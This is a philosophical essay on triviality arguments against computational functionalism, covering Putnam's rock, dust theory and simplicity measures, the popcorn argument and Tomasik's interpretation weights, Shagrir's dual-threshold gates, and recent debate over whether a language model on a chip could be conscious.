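Suppose I give D a prior probability of one half. If P(O | not D) is close to 1 and P(O | D) is one in a billion, then P(D | O) is about one in a billion.

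The example of a rock shows why P(O | D) might be so small. If we divide an hour of the rock's history into sixty one-minute regions, as in Putnam's construction, and give each region one of M's four labels, there are 4⁶⁰, or about 10³⁶, possible sequences. There are 256 possible tables for four states, each with four possible starting states, so at most 1,024 of the sequences follow one of these tables. If each label stands for a moment of experience and all the sequences are equally real, fewer than one in 10³³ of these sequences of experience follow a fixed rule of this kind.

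Egan argues that our world is far more orderly than observers need, so the fact that observers can't survive in chaos doesn't explain all the order we see. A person's brain could work normally while the stars jumped about at random. A theory on which all arrangements are real has to explain why we aren't among the many more observers who see something like that.

The argument depends on a measure, which is a rule for how much weight each arrangement gets. The rock example gave every mapping equal weight, a natural choice for a pure dust theorist, who thinks that no mapping is better than another. The argument also assumes that I should reason as if I had been chosen at random from all observers, although nobody made such a choice.

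We can't use counting to compare how common orderly and chaotic arrangements are if there are infinitely many of them. Suppose both kinds can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. We could list a billion chaotic arrangements for every orderly one, or a billion orderly arrangements for every chaotic one, and neither list would leave anything out. Egan's claim that there are billions of times more chaotic arrangements therefore has no clear meaning until we choose a measure, and the dust has no space, time or structure that could favour one measure over another.

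Without a measure, dust theory gives us no reason to expect order, or even to expect the floor to stay solid for the next second. A dust theorist who wants to avoid that result needs to add a measure and defend it, so the argument doesn't refute every possible dust theory.

### Giving more weight to simple worlds

Moravec thinks we are most likely to find ourselves in the simplest worlds that could contain us, because they require the fewest specific conditions. He compares this to how we come across the number 5 more often than the number 53,783,425,456. Our minds now depend on trillions of cells that work only under the present physical laws, so the simplest continuation of our experience is one in which those laws still hold. He expects this to be true only until death, when our consciousness would continue in the next simplest world.

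Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* defines the weight of a pattern as the probability that a general-purpose computer will produce it when given random bits as its program. If the shortest program for a pattern has K bits, the pattern's weight is roughly 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit halves it.

Finney suspects that the shortest programs for observers like us have two parts, one that creates a lawful universe and one that picks out the observer. Suppose, with invented figures, that these parts take 10,000 bits together, while a program that spells out the observer directly takes a million. The first program then has a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ and the second about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Chaotic surroundings are easy to add to the second program, because any random bits will do, but the observer still takes a million bits to specify. Most of the weight therefore goes to observers in lawful worlds.

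The physicist Markus Müller uses the same kind of weighting to explain why order continues. *Law without law* (2017) starts with the state of an observer and doesn't assume an external world. The chance of each next state depends only on how well it fits a short program that also produces the earlier ones. *Mind before matter* (2018) describes a theorem about any yes-or-no test that a computer could apply to these states. If the answer has been "yes" for long enough, it will very probably be "yes" next time. Roughly, this is because a program that breaks the pattern at a particular moment needs extra bits to specify that moment.

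These measures would answer Egan's objection, but the reasons for accepting them are limited. Moravec's comparison doesn't help much, because we often meet the number 5 for ordinary reasons, such as having five fingers. Finney points out that his distribution is within a constant factor of any other, and treats it as the natural default. That may make it a good starting point for guessing, but it doesn't follow that short programs make observers more numerous or more real. The weights also depend partly on the choice of computer, just as the length of a mapping depends on the choice of programming language.

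A simplicity measure also makes the dust theory much less striking. If a rock contains a mind only under an enormously long mapping, that mapping adds almost nothing to the mind's weight. The dust theorist can still say that the mind is there, but has to treat it as almost negligible. This result is close to that of Millhouse's proposal about short mappings, which would exclude the mind.

### Stoica's argument from a coherent mind

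The physicist Ovidiu Cristinel Stoica uses the order in our experience to argue against computational theories of mind. In *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?* (2023), he proves that we can reinterpret a computer's run on one input as a run of the same program on any other input. The proof requires that the program keep its input in memory and that the computer have a clock that never repeats.

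Under these conditions, runs on different inputs never pass through the same state. So we can swap the labels of two whole runs, step by step, and every transition will still follow the program. The swap covers what the computer would have done with every input, so the usual requirement that an implementation support counterfactuals doesn't rule it out.

Stoica's example is a program that checks whether two friends have divided some coins fairly. They have three 5c coins, two 10c coins and a 25c coin, worth 60c in total. The program adds the first friend's coins and subtracts the second friend's, so a result of 0 means the division is fair. Stoica runs it only for the case where the first friend gets everything, and the result is 60. He then decodes this into the result for any other division by subtracting twice the value of the second friend's coins. If the second friend gets the 25c coin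 and one 5c coin, for example, the decoded result is 60 − 2 × 30 = 0.

Stoica takes this as experimental proof that the computer checked all the divisions at once. But to decode the result, we have to add up the second friend's coins, which is most of the work of checking the division. He considers the objection that decoding merely undoes the calculation and repeats it for another input, and replies that his formula does this in a single step, but that doesn't show that the original computer did the work. As with Aaronson's waterfall, the decoder would be just as useful without the run it supposedly reads.

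The swap also treats each state of the computer as a single unit, so it needn't preserve the separate parts that Chalmers requires. Stoica argues that this requirement would make universal computers impossible, because a universal machine can simulate others with a quite different structure. That would follow if the two machines had to have the same parts. But a simulation normally stores each part of the simulated machine in a definite place, even if it moves the data around, which is much more restrictive than allowing any swap of whole states.

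Stoica next applies the result to minds. We could reinterpret an AI that has learned our history as one that has learned the history of the *Star Wars* universe. If the human mind is a computation, each brain likewise runs a vast number of minds with different beliefs. Most of these minds, such as one that believes it lives on the tenth floor of a one-storey house, are incoherent, because there are far more ways to combine beliefs inconsistently than consistently.

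Stoica asks readers to consider their own minds. Let H be the hypothesis that the mind is a computation, and C the observation that one's own mind is reasonably consistent. Stoica sets P(C | not H) at 1 and P(C | H) at an extremely small number. Given these values, a reader who starts undecided about H should become almost certain that it is false. One objection is that evolution would have eliminated incoherent minds. Stoica replies that only the body has to survive, and all its minds would survive with it. To avoid counting minds that couldn't follow the argument, he considers only those that remember reading it.

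The argument works only if all these minds have equal weight. Stoica defends this by saying that relabelling can turn any of them into any other, so none should be more probable than the rest. But relabelling preserves only the order of whole states. If having a mind also depends on how a brain's parts affect one another, most of the relabelled versions aren't minds at all. A simplicity measure would also give them unequal weights.

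Another problem with C is that many incoherent minds would presumably feel consistent, as people often do in dreams, so feeling consistent is weaker evidence than Stoica assumes. He answers that we also have to trust our own reasoning in science and mathematics. That is fair, but anyone who trusts their own reasoning has already set aside the possibility that they are one of the incoherent minds.

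Even if we accept the probabilities, the evidence counts only against holding two claims together: that the right computation is enough for a mind, and that every relabelling of a brain's states is a computation the brain really runs. Stoica gives up the first claim. A functionalist can instead give up the second, as Egan gives up the idea that every arrangement of dust is equally real. The functionalist would then expect a brain to have the one coherent mind its owner seems to find.

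## Whether arbitrary physical processes have moral weight

Suppose that suffering consists in running one computation and joy in running another. If every physical system runs every computation, a pan of boiling water both suffers and feels joy. Helping anyone would also be pointless, because no act could change the amount of suffering. When a dog's leg is caught in a trap, for example, its brain runs the computation for suffering along with every other computation. After someone opens the trap, the dog's brain still runs all of them, and so do the trap and the stones around it.

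### The popcorn argument

Michael Johnson (2017), in *Against Functionalism*, used this problem to criticise the Foundational Research Institute, a Berlin group that studied how to reduce suffering, and especially the writings of its co-founder Brian Tomasik. Johnson imagines someone shaking a bag of popcorn. Under some mapping, the popcorn's movements simulate a person being tortured, but under other mappings they don't. Johnson thinks that anyone who takes suffering to be a computation can't clearly say whether the shaking tortured someone, because there is no objective way to work out which computations a physical system performs. He concludes that computation is too indefinite to constitute suffering.

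Johnson's case is weak where it relies on Gordon McCabe's point that one logical state of a computer corresponds to many exact electronic states. Alex Mennen replied in the comments on Johnson's essay that a system can have several reasonable interpretations without having every interpretation, and he is right. Each stop of the spring-driven pointer corresponds to a vast number of arrangements of atoms, but it doesn't follow that the pointer computes everything. Johnson answered that many people had tried to say what makes an interpretation reasonable and had made no progress.

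Mennen also suspected that the mapping would have to do nearly all of the popcorn's computing, as it does for Aaronson's waterfall. David Manheim developed this reply in *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* (2024). We can pair the first step of any program with the number 1, the second with 2, and so on. The whole numbers then "implement" the program as well as the popcorn does, but we must first run the program elsewhere to find out what each number stands for. If the program simulates torture, Manheim would say that any suffering happened during that earlier run.

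One commenter objected that nobody needs to construct the mapping. If a suitable mapping exists, and the right computation is enough for suffering, then the popcorn suffers even though no earlier run took place. Another commenter said that Manheim had excluded some interpretations without showing how to find the correct one, and Manheim conceded that "refuting" was perhaps too strong. The first objection is fair against someone who accepts the simple mapping account, but it has less force against someone who asks what the popcorn contributes. The same shaking can be mapped equally well to torture or to a pleasant afternoon, so nothing about the popcorn favors either mapping.

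Another reply is that the popcorn lacks the right counterfactual structure. A tortured person would feel relief if the torturer stopped, but nothing ensures that the popcorn would move into a state labelled "relief". Tomasik is reluctant to make such structure a strict requirement because, like Bishop, he finds it hard to believe that deleting a program's unused branches would make it less conscious.

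### Tomasik's weights

In *How to Interpret a Physical System as a Mind*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik says he thinks there is no fact about which computation a system is really running, apart from the laws of physics it follows. He also doesn't think consciousness is a further property that a system either has or lacks. He compares it to being a table. We could mentally carve a table shape out of any large block of stone, but we don't conclude that the block is full of tables, because some objects are much more naturally described as tables than others.

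He therefore proposes to count every interpretation of a system, but not equally. If p is a physical system, i an interpretation, and c(p, i) the computation that p performs under i, then

moral value of p = Σ V(c(p, i)) × w(p, i),

where V is the value of the computation, w is the weight of the interpretation, and the weights for each system add up to 1. An interpretation gets more weight if it is simple, if the system's transitions are reliable, and if they would also have been right with other inputs. A mapping to torture therefore counts for something in the case of the popcorn, but for very little.

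Tomasik favours ordinary interpretations because they help us predict things. If we learn that the thirst signals in a dog's brain are active, we can expect the dog to look for its water bowl. If someone tells us that certain molecules in a wall represent a dog's thirst, we learn nothing about where those molecules will go next.

The weights also make it worthwhile to help the dog in the trap. Suppose its pain has a weight close to 1, and all the contrived pains in the surrounding matter add up to B. Opening the trap reduces the total from about 1 + B to about B. If B is finite and we can't affect it, we can ignore it when deciding what to do.

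Tomasik makes a similar point about bets. Three identical computer copies of a person are running, one in a blue room and two in red rooms, and none can see its surroundings. They must all make the same bet on the colour of their room. If they bet on red, two of the three win. If the person also identified with copies that the walls implement under contrived interpretations, some of those copies would win whatever the bet, and the choice would hardly matter.

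### How quickly a rock's mind fades

For simplicity, Tomasik suggests a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that carries out the mapping. If the ordinary interpretation of a suffering creature's brain has a weight of 1, an interpretation that needs n extra bits has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ.

The number of bits needed to map a rock to M depends on how we write the mapping. If we list one of M's four labels for each minute, each label takes two bits, so an hour takes 120 bits and the weight is about 10⁻³⁶. But if the rock contains a clock, we can instead include M's table in the mapping and work out the labels from the clock. The table and the starting state take only ten bits, plus some instructions for using them, and the total no longer grows with the length of the run. In general, a mapping from a clock to a mind needs about as many bits as a program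 for that mind. For a human mind, which depends on trillions of connections between neurons, a million bits is probably a very low estimate.

The table also shows the total if the same interpretation applied to 10⁸⁰ systems, roughly the number of hydrogen atoms in the observable universe. This number is generous, since a single atom is unlikely to contain a suitable clock.

| Extra bits | Weight in one system | Total over 10⁸⁰ systems |
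|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10⁻³ | about 10⁷⁷ |
| 100 | about 10⁻³⁰ | about 10⁵⁰ |
| 266 | about 10⁻⁸⁰ | about 1 |
| 1,000 | about 10⁻³⁰¹ | about 10⁻²²¹ |
| 1,000,000 | about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰³⁰ | about 10⁻³⁰⁰⁹⁵⁰ |

Contrived human minds therefore have negligible total weight, even if every atom has one. The total matters for creatures simple enough that their mappings need fewer than 266 extra bits, because the number of systems more than makes up for the small weight of each.

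Adding up interpretations is harder than adding up systems. The total weight of the descriptions that fit suffering minds depends on how many bits must be right, not on how many bits there are. Suppose each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible 1,000-bit descriptions has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If all of them described suffering minds, their weights would add up to 1 and the penalty for complexity would achieve nothing, but most strings of bits don't describe a mind. If 900 of the bits must be exactly right and the other 100 can be anything, 2¹⁰⁰ descriptions work. Their total weight is 2⁻⁹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁷¹, which is still negligible after we multiply it by 10⁸⁰.

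### Suffering in simple physics

Tomasik recognises that his formula greatly favours simple computations. We can map any process to an automaton that changes state once, by calling everything before noon the first state and everything after noon the second. Either such computations have almost no value or, as Tomasik is willing to consider, they matter more in total than all people and animals.

*Is There Suffering in Fundamental Physics?* explores the possibility that simple physical systems each have a tiny amount of sentience, which could add up to a large total. If a hydrogen atom had 10⁻⁷⁰ times as much sentience as a person, all the hydrogen in the observable universe would have about as much as ten billion people. Putnam presented his theorem as a refutation of functionalism, but Tomasik says that a functionalist can take it as evidence that simple systems have some degree of mental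 life. This fits the view he defended in *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness* (2014), that all physical processes are computations and that consciousness is intrinsic to computation.

The conclusion depends completely on the figure of 10⁻⁷⁰, which is only an illustration. At 10⁻¹⁰⁰, all the hydrogen would have far less sentience than one person. In *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, Magnus Vinding agrees that we can't rule out suffering in bacteria or in fundamental physics, but thinks there are reasons to doubt it. Being unable to rule something out doesn't show how likely it is, let alone set a minimum of one part in 10⁷⁰.

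Putnam's theorem also gives little support to the idea that atoms suffer. It applies equally to every automaton, including any for joy or suffering, so it can't show that an atom has one kind of mental life rather than another. Tomasik's better argument is that nature seems to contain no sharp line between simple processes and minds. This is a reason to consider atoms themselves, without a contrived mapping from their states to a computation.

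### Whether the weights are a fact or a choice

Tomasik treats the weights as part of an ethical theory, not as measurements of a hidden quantity of consciousness, so in his view someone who prefers different weights has made no factual mistake. Johnson regards this as a serious defect, because people who accept such a view can't settle their disagreements. For example, Tomasik thinks that many animals suffer, while the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also takes a computational view, is confident that they don't. The comparison with tables is less reassuring here because an animal's treatment may depend on whether people decide that it suffers, whereas little depends on whether they call a flat rock a table.

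The weights must add up to 1, and there are 2ⁿ descriptions of n bits, so the average weight of those descriptions can't be more than 2⁻ⁿ. But the weights could fall faster. With weights of 4⁻ⁿ, a contrived mind would become negligible across 10⁸⁰ systems at about 133 bits instead of 266. Physics gives no reason to prefer either rule.

It is also unclear why suffering should matter less because it is harder to describe. Suppose a computer simulates a person in pain, and an engineer scrambles the way it stores its data, so that the mapping from physical states to the simulation needs 256 more bits. The simulated person's moral weight falls by a factor of about 10⁷⁷, although they still complain and would respond to help exactly as before. Tomasik could restore some weight by giving more credit for reliability and correct responses to other inputs. But then those features, rather than simplicity,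 would explain why the person matters.

*Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* discusses a similar problem, from a talk by a writer called cube_flipper. "SI" is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that gives shorter hypotheses a higher initial probability. According to the argument, a complete theory of one's own experience has three parts: the laws of physics, a rule for reading experiences off a region of space and time, and a pointer to the region that contains oneself. If experience depends on something like the brain's electromagnetic field, the rule may be fairly short. If it depends on computation, the rule must also interpret logic gates, machine code, programming languages and so on, so the argument favours the physical theory.

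The essay questions this conclusion and suggests that there is probably a simple general definition of implementation, though it admits that nobody has found one. Such a definition would also affect Tomasik's weights, because a short rule that covered both brains and computers would make the theory only slightly more complex, without needing a separate penalty for every layer of software in every machine. The rule might also exclude the popcorn altogether, in which case we would no longer need weights to deal with it.

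Tomasik measures length "in some description language", so his weights depend on the choice of language, as Millhouse's proposal does. A mind that needs a million extra bits will probably have negligible weight in any ordinary language. But the threshold of 266 bits for simple creatures may be far shorter than a program that translates one language into another, so simple physical processes could matter more than all human beings under one language and hardly matter under another.

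### Alternatives to weighting

We could give contrived implementations no weight instead of a tiny one. Many of the proposed conditions on implementation would exclude the popcorn, leaving nothing to add up over 10⁸⁰ systems. Such a condition would have to settle where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which inputs and outputs to consider, and what their states mean, three choices that *Are algorithms always arbitrary?* lists as usually considered arbitrary. A sharp condition would also be awkward if an engineer could scramble a simulated person's memory little by little, because at some step the person's pain would go from mattering fully to not mattering at all. But if scrambling leaves the causal connections between the parts intact, a condition based on those connections would treat the person the same throughout, which seems a better result than the weights give.

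Johnson prefers to give up the computational view of suffering. He proposes that every experience corresponds to a precise mathematical object, and that the more symmetrical the object, the more pleasant the experience. But the popcorn argument refutes only a computational view that accepts contrived mappings. Tomasik adds that theories about the brain can face the same problem. Philosophers often use the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, as an example of what pain might be. If anything with the right structure counts as a C-fibre, we can mentally carve one out of any block of matter. We can prevent this by requiring particular chemicals in particular places, but we might then have to deny that an alien with a different chemistry could feel pain.

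The joys and agonies of contrived minds would cancel exactly only if their mappings had equal weights. For every mapping under which the popcorn is in agony, there may be another under which it is equally happy. But if the agony mapping takes 1,000 bits to specify and the joy mapping takes 1,001, half of the agony's weight remains. This hardly matters for such complicated minds, but it could for simple ones with vast numbers of instances. Without weights, there may be infinitely many joys and infinitely many agonies, and their sum would be undefined for the same reason that we couldn't count orderly and chaotic arrangements of dust. Cancellation also fails for anyone who thinks that no amount of joy makes up for extreme suffering.

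We also can't swap the labels "pain" and "joy" arbitrarily. In one of Tomasik's examples, an agent repeats an action after receiving the signals 0011, 0110 and 0111, but avoids it after receiving 1111, 1011 and 1000. The simplest interpretation is that signals starting with 0 are rewards and those starting with 1 are punishments. Under the reverse interpretation, the agent seeks punishment, which makes it a different and stranger mind.

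Behaviour doesn't always show whether a simple agent's life is good or bad. In the discussion of Johnson's essay, Tomasik compares someone who stays indoors because it is even colder outside with someone who stays in to enjoy a party. We can model either of them with rewards that are all positive or all negative, because adding the same amount to every reward leaves the behaviour unchanged. This ambiguity doesn't imply that the agent has equal amounts of joy and pain.

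If swapping labels could cancel the popcorn's agony, it could also cancel the pain of the dog in the trap, since we can relabel the states of the dog's brain too. To avoid that conclusion, we need a reason to prefer the ordinary interpretation of the dog's brain, and the same reason would let us disregard the popcorn without needing to cancel its agony.

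## What the arguments imply for computational functionalism and AI

The triviality argument depends on both computational sufficiency and unlimited pancomputationalism. Chalmers and most other critics reject unlimited pancomputationalism; Putnam, Searle and Bishop reject sufficiency; and Anderson and Piccinini accept neither. A few philosophers instead accept that rocks implement every computation but deny that this is a problem for computational functionalism.

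### Liberal implementation without sufficiency

Schweizer accepts that a bucket of water runs the same program as a human brain, but rejects computational sufficiency, the premise that running the right program is enough for having a mind. Running the program may still be fundamental to the brain's having a mind, even if it isn't enough by itself. The program might, for example, be a version of the language of thought, a hypothetical system of inner sentences that the brain manipulates according to their form.

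Schweizer's counterexample is a possible future for cognitive science in which neuroscientists find a mapping from brain states to inner sentences and use it to make two kinds of prediction. They check whether the brain enters the neural state that corresponds to the program's next state, and whether the person says what the program would have said. If these predictions kept succeeding, the program would explain a great deal about human thought. The bucket could still be mapped to the same program, but it does nothing that needs a psychological explanation. Schweizer accepts that the bucket implements the program but doesn't think this matters.

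The neuroscientists' mapping must also follow the causal path from what a person hears to what the person says. Two systems with the same behaviour can differ in this path, so the theory doesn't collapse into behaviourism as Putnam predicted. Schweizer sets this requirement for a good explanation of the brain, but doesn't tighten the general conditions for implementing a computation.

Schweizer concludes that the triviality argument is invalid. This is slightly misleading, since the argument is valid once it includes the sufficiency premise. But the counterexample does show that liberal implementation needn't make a computational theory of the mind empty. Without that premise, the theory no longer implies that anything running the right program has a mind, which Schweizer considers no loss. Geologists and biologists likewise have no formula that matter need only satisfy to be a tectonic plate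 or a brain. He thinks having a mind is a matter of degree across many capacities, with no sharp line between amoebas and apes.

This treatment works better for planning and language than for feeling. Geologists may settle a borderline case by choosing the more useful classification, but it is much harder to believe that an animal's pain could depend on what is useful to anyone else.

### Computation relative to a way of regarding a system

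Curtis-Trudel also accepts that every physical system implements every computation, but adds that a system does so only relative to a labelling scheme, which groups the system's physical states and labels each group. He compares this to the logician Gottlob Frege's example of a pile of playing cards, which is fifty-two if we count cards and one if we count packs. We could give the pile almost any number by counting other units, such as half-cards or quarter-cards. Counting still isn't trivial, because a person who asks how many cards there are has already chosen what to count.

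Vision scientists similarly group brain states by features such as how often neurons fire. Under these groupings, a rock computes nothing because it has no neurons, and a damaged visual system computes something different from a healthy one. That difference helps explain why some people with brain injuries have trouble grasping objects. The rock still runs these computations under other groupings, but vision scientists have no reason to use them.

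In a reply on The Brains Blog, Anderson and Piccinini object to the comparison with counting. Each count depends on a real way of dividing the pile into parts, and each division has exactly one number of parts. They argue that contrived mappings capture nothing about a system's structure or how it changes. Putnam's rock supports their objection. Putnam labels the rock's states using a record of its history, so the labels predict nothing, contrary to Curtis-Trudel's claim that once we have fixed them, we can predict that the rock will go from state B to state A.

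This matters little in cognitive science, where nobody would choose such labels. Curtis-Trudel defends scientific explanations and doesn't discuss experience, for which the relativity is a more serious problem. Suppose being in pain consists in implementing a certain computation. A dog with its leg in a trap implements it under a scheme based on its neurons, and a stone next to the trap implements it under a contrived scheme. We can't answer "how many?" until we know what to count, but "is the dog in pain?" seems to be a complete question, since the dog would be in pain even if nobody had ever thought of a labelling scheme.

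If implementing the computation under any scheme is enough for pain, then the stone is in pain too. If only some schemes count, the functionalist has restricted implementation and must defend the restriction on grounds other than its usefulness to scientists.

The remaining option is to say that pain is relative to a scheme, in the way that a passenger can be moving relative to the road and at rest relative to the car. That relativity is harmless for motion, but the stone would then be in pain relative to one scheme just as the dog is relative to another, and our interests would be the only reason to help the dog rather than the stone. Curtis-Trudel's proposal therefore protects computational explanations better than it protects computational sufficiency.

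### Two computations in one circuit

Excluding the rock doesn't guarantee that each system has only one mind. Shagrir showed in 2012 how a single circuit could run two computations of similar complexity. He started with a gate that distinguishes low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (over 5) voltages. The gate's output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise.

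| Inputs | Output | If only high counts as 1 | If middle and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The gate computes "and" under the stricter threshold and "or" under the looser one. Block's gate also computed a different function when we swapped the digits, but here a higher voltage stands for 1 in both cases and only the threshold changes. The groupings don't look contrived, and the gate would respond correctly to any inputs, so it satisfies the strong conditionals.

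Another of Shagrir's gates computes "and" under both thresholds. If both inputs are at 3 volts, they count as 0s under one threshold, so the gate computes 0, and as 1s under the other, so it computes 1. A machine made of such gates could run two copies of the same program at once, each in a different state. If running the program were enough for a mind, Shagrir suggests, one of the machine's two minds might see a red wall while the other saw a blue one.

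One of the three-range gates Shagrir describes is impossible. It is supposed to compute "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1, under the 5-volt threshold, and "not both" under the 2.5-volt threshold. Suppose the inputs are 6 and 3 volts. They count as 1 and 0 under the higher threshold, so the output must be over 5 volts. But they both count as 1 under the lower threshold, so the output must also be under 2.5 volts.

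Four ranges would solve the problem. One labelling could separate the two lower ranges from the two upper ones, and another could separate the inner two from the outer two. Each pair of digits would have its own range, and the gate could handle the two computations independently. But each wire would then carry two signals, so it would be little stranger for the machine to have two minds than for two programs on one computer to have one each.

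Chalmers had already accepted that two AI programs on one computer might have two minds, and this didn't trouble him. Shagrir is more troubled, because the additional minds would be deluded and have no effect on anything. If a robot's motors respond only to voltages over 5 volts, a mind that depends on a different threshold might decide to raise the robot's arm and believe it had done so, although its decision made no difference. Anyone who accepts computational sufficiency would have to ask how they know their own mind isn't like this.

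Still, the problem is far smaller than the one Putnam raised, and Shagrir's argument gives no reason to think that human brains contain a second mind. An engineer would have to design the circuit to implement both computations, and Shagrir grants that ordinary systems may often implement only one automaton of a given complexity.

### The abstraction fallacy

The current dispute about AI has revived Searle's claim that computation depends on an observer. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that no program can make a machine conscious. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, but, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026), states that the findings don't reflect the company's views. The main argument has four steps:

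1. Voltages in a chip vary continuously. Physics can make some of them stable, as when a transistor settles at 5 volts, but a stable voltage isn't yet a symbol.
2. A voltage becomes a symbol only when someone treats a range of different physical states as the same member of a finite alphabet. Lerchner calls this person the mapmaker.
3. The mapmaker must already be conscious, because the concepts that the symbols stand for come from experience.
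4. Computation therefore depends on consciousness and can't produce it.

Lerchner illustrates the second step with a device that goes through a fixed series of voltages. Depending on the mapping, the series could be a melody, the same melody backwards, or a stream of share prices. He applies the argument to neural networks too, because a chip stores each activation as a number from a finite set. The argument also covers analogue computers, because somebody has to decide what their continuous quantities mean.

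On this view, simulating a brain on a computer doesn't produce consciousness, just as simulating photosynthesis doesn't produce glucose. Lerchner concludes that even a highly capable general AI would be a tool without feelings, so its developers needn't worry about its welfare. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, whereas Lerchner allows that an artificial system could be conscious because of its physical constitution, though not because of its program.

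The melody example, like Block's voltages, shows that labels can depend on an observer, but not that causes do. Lerchner says that a change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event that makes no difference to the computation because the mapmaker has given both voltages the same label. But the next transistor responds to both voltages in the same way whether or not anyone has labelled them, so the chip's own parts group the voltages.

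Lerchner also argues that a symbol's meaning has no effect in a computer. A logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, even if that voltage is supposed to represent pain. But we can still say that pain affects what people do, although neurons fire because charged particles cross their membranes. Lerchner answers that in a living body the experience is itself a physical process. A functionalist can say the same about a pattern of causes in a chip. To reject that reply, Lerchner needs a separate reason to think that such a pattern can't be an experience.

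Another part of the argument is that if running a program produced experience, the chip's material alone would have to be capable of consciousness, whatever program it ran. This doesn't follow, because different programs put different charges in the chip's memory and make different transistors switch. Similarly, an awake brain and an anaesthetised one are made of the same material, but their activity differs.

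### Computation fixed by a system's own organisation

Shuqin Ma and Ryota Kanai reply to Lerchner in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026). They agree that labels depend on an observer and that a theory of consciousness can't rest on labels. But they point out that describing a computation involves three kinds of choice:

- We choose labels, for example by calling a voltage 1 or a musical note.
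- We choose what to describe, such as the voltages in a certain circuit, and what interventions to consider.
- We choose how finely to divide the states of whatever we are describing.

Changing the labels never changes a prediction about what would happen if an engineer altered a voltage. Choosing a different circuit or different variables does change the predictions, so experiments can show that a choice was bad. Ma and Kanai argue that once we have chosen the circuit and variables, the system's responses can determine how finely to divide its states. One proposal is to use the division that gives the most information about what follows each intervention.

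Ma and Kanai therefore require any computational property that matters to consciousness to survive a change of labels. It must also involve parts that affect one another, as shown by what happens when someone alters one of them. Meeting both requirements isn't meant to be enough for consciousness. A small network that settles into stored patterns and corrects minor disturbances meets both, but Ma and Kanai don't consider it a plausible candidate for having experiences.

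Bishop and Nasuto object that accounts of this kind still require someone to choose the system's states and boundaries. Ma and Kanai admit that their account depends on such choices, but an experiment can refute them, unlike a choice between a melody and share prices. A better objection is that several choices may pass the test. For example, both thresholds for Shagrir's gate correctly predict its response to every input. A companion paper, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, leaves open whether a system can be conscious at several levels of description at once.

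In that paper, Kanai and Ma distinguish implementing a computation from intrinsically realizing it. Intrinsic realization requires each group of physical states to affect how the system behaves and responds to interventions. This requirement is a reason to exclude the clock and dial as well as Putnam's rock. The clock's first, fourth and seventh positions all have the label A, but nothing in the rock responds to what they have in common.

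Kanai and Ma also use a small example to show why matching behaviour isn't enough. A system has two digits, x and y, and receives a new input digit at each step. The new x is the old y. The new y is 1 if exactly one of the old x and the input was 1. The output is always x. They compare three machines that give the same outputs:

- A machine with two registers, which it updates at every step.
- A circuit with a separate pair of components for every step, each of which works only once.
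- A table that lists the right output for every series of inputs.

An engineer can hold y at 1 throughout a run by fixing one register in the first machine, but has to fix a whole series of components in the circuit. Nothing in the table corresponds to y unless someone adds it through an interpretation. Only the machine with registers has a lasting component that keeps affecting itself through others, so only that machine could be conscious if consciousness requires such a component. Block's conversation tree would fail this requirement for the same reason as the table. The example doesn't show that consciousness has this requirement, and Kanai and Ma leave that question to other theories.

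Chrisley's more modest reply to Lerchner is that a program may be one necessary part of what makes a machine conscious. This reply still requires some restriction on which physical systems count as implementing a program. If every rock ran every program, lacking the right program could never be the reason a rock wasn't conscious.

### A language model on a chip

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* classifies fourteen objections to conscious digital machines by whether they apply at the level of a system's inputs and outputs, its algorithm, or its physical structure. It puts the triviality arguments at the level of physical structure. It also separates objections that count only against computational functionalism from those that make digital consciousness unlikely or impossible.

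On that scale, the triviality argument alone is a weak objection to conscious AI. Someone who gives up computational sufficiency because of Putnam's rock has learned nothing about silicon, and can still think that a chip is conscious for some physical reason. The positions have quite different implications for a language model:

| Position | A rock | A language model on a chip |
|---|---|---|
| The simple mapping account with computational sufficiency | Runs every computation and has every mind | The same as the rock |
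| Restricted implementation with sufficiency (Chalmers) | Runs no computation complex enough for a mind | Has a mind if it runs the right computation |
| Liberal implementation without sufficiency (Schweizer) | Runs every computation but has no mental capacities | Has a mind to the degree that it has the relevant capacities |
| Implementation relative to a scheme (Curtis-Trudel) | Runs every computation, but under schemes that explain nothing | Runs its program under the engineers' scheme, which leaves open what it feels |
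| Computation depends on an observer (Searle, Lerchner) | Computes only if someone interprets it | Computes for its users, but isn't conscious because of its program |
| Intrinsic computational functionalism (Ma and Kanai) | Lacks the required organisation | May have the required organisation, depending on its design |
| Computation as one necessary part (Chrisley) | Lacks the right program, if implementation is restricted | May have the right program but lack something else |

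Every position except the simple mapping account with sufficiency implies a difference between the rock and the chip. For Searle and Lerchner, they differ only in their physical make-up and in how people use them. On the other views, a language model really does something that a rock doesn't. It would have produced different words if the user had typed a different question, and its calculations depend on one another in a complicated way.

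It is less clear which parts of the chip matter. A chip's circuits usually calculate the activations of many artificial neurons in turn and reuse the same memory, so an artificial neuron has no permanent place in the hardware. Like virtual memory, this poses a difficulty for Chalmers's requirement of separate regions. It matters even more to supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the causal structure of a physical system. Some of them argue that an ordinary computer could copy another system's functions perfectly without having its experiences. Kanai and Ma reply that this argument assumes the relevant units are pieces of hardware, whereas a system's own organisation might depend on combinations of those pieces.

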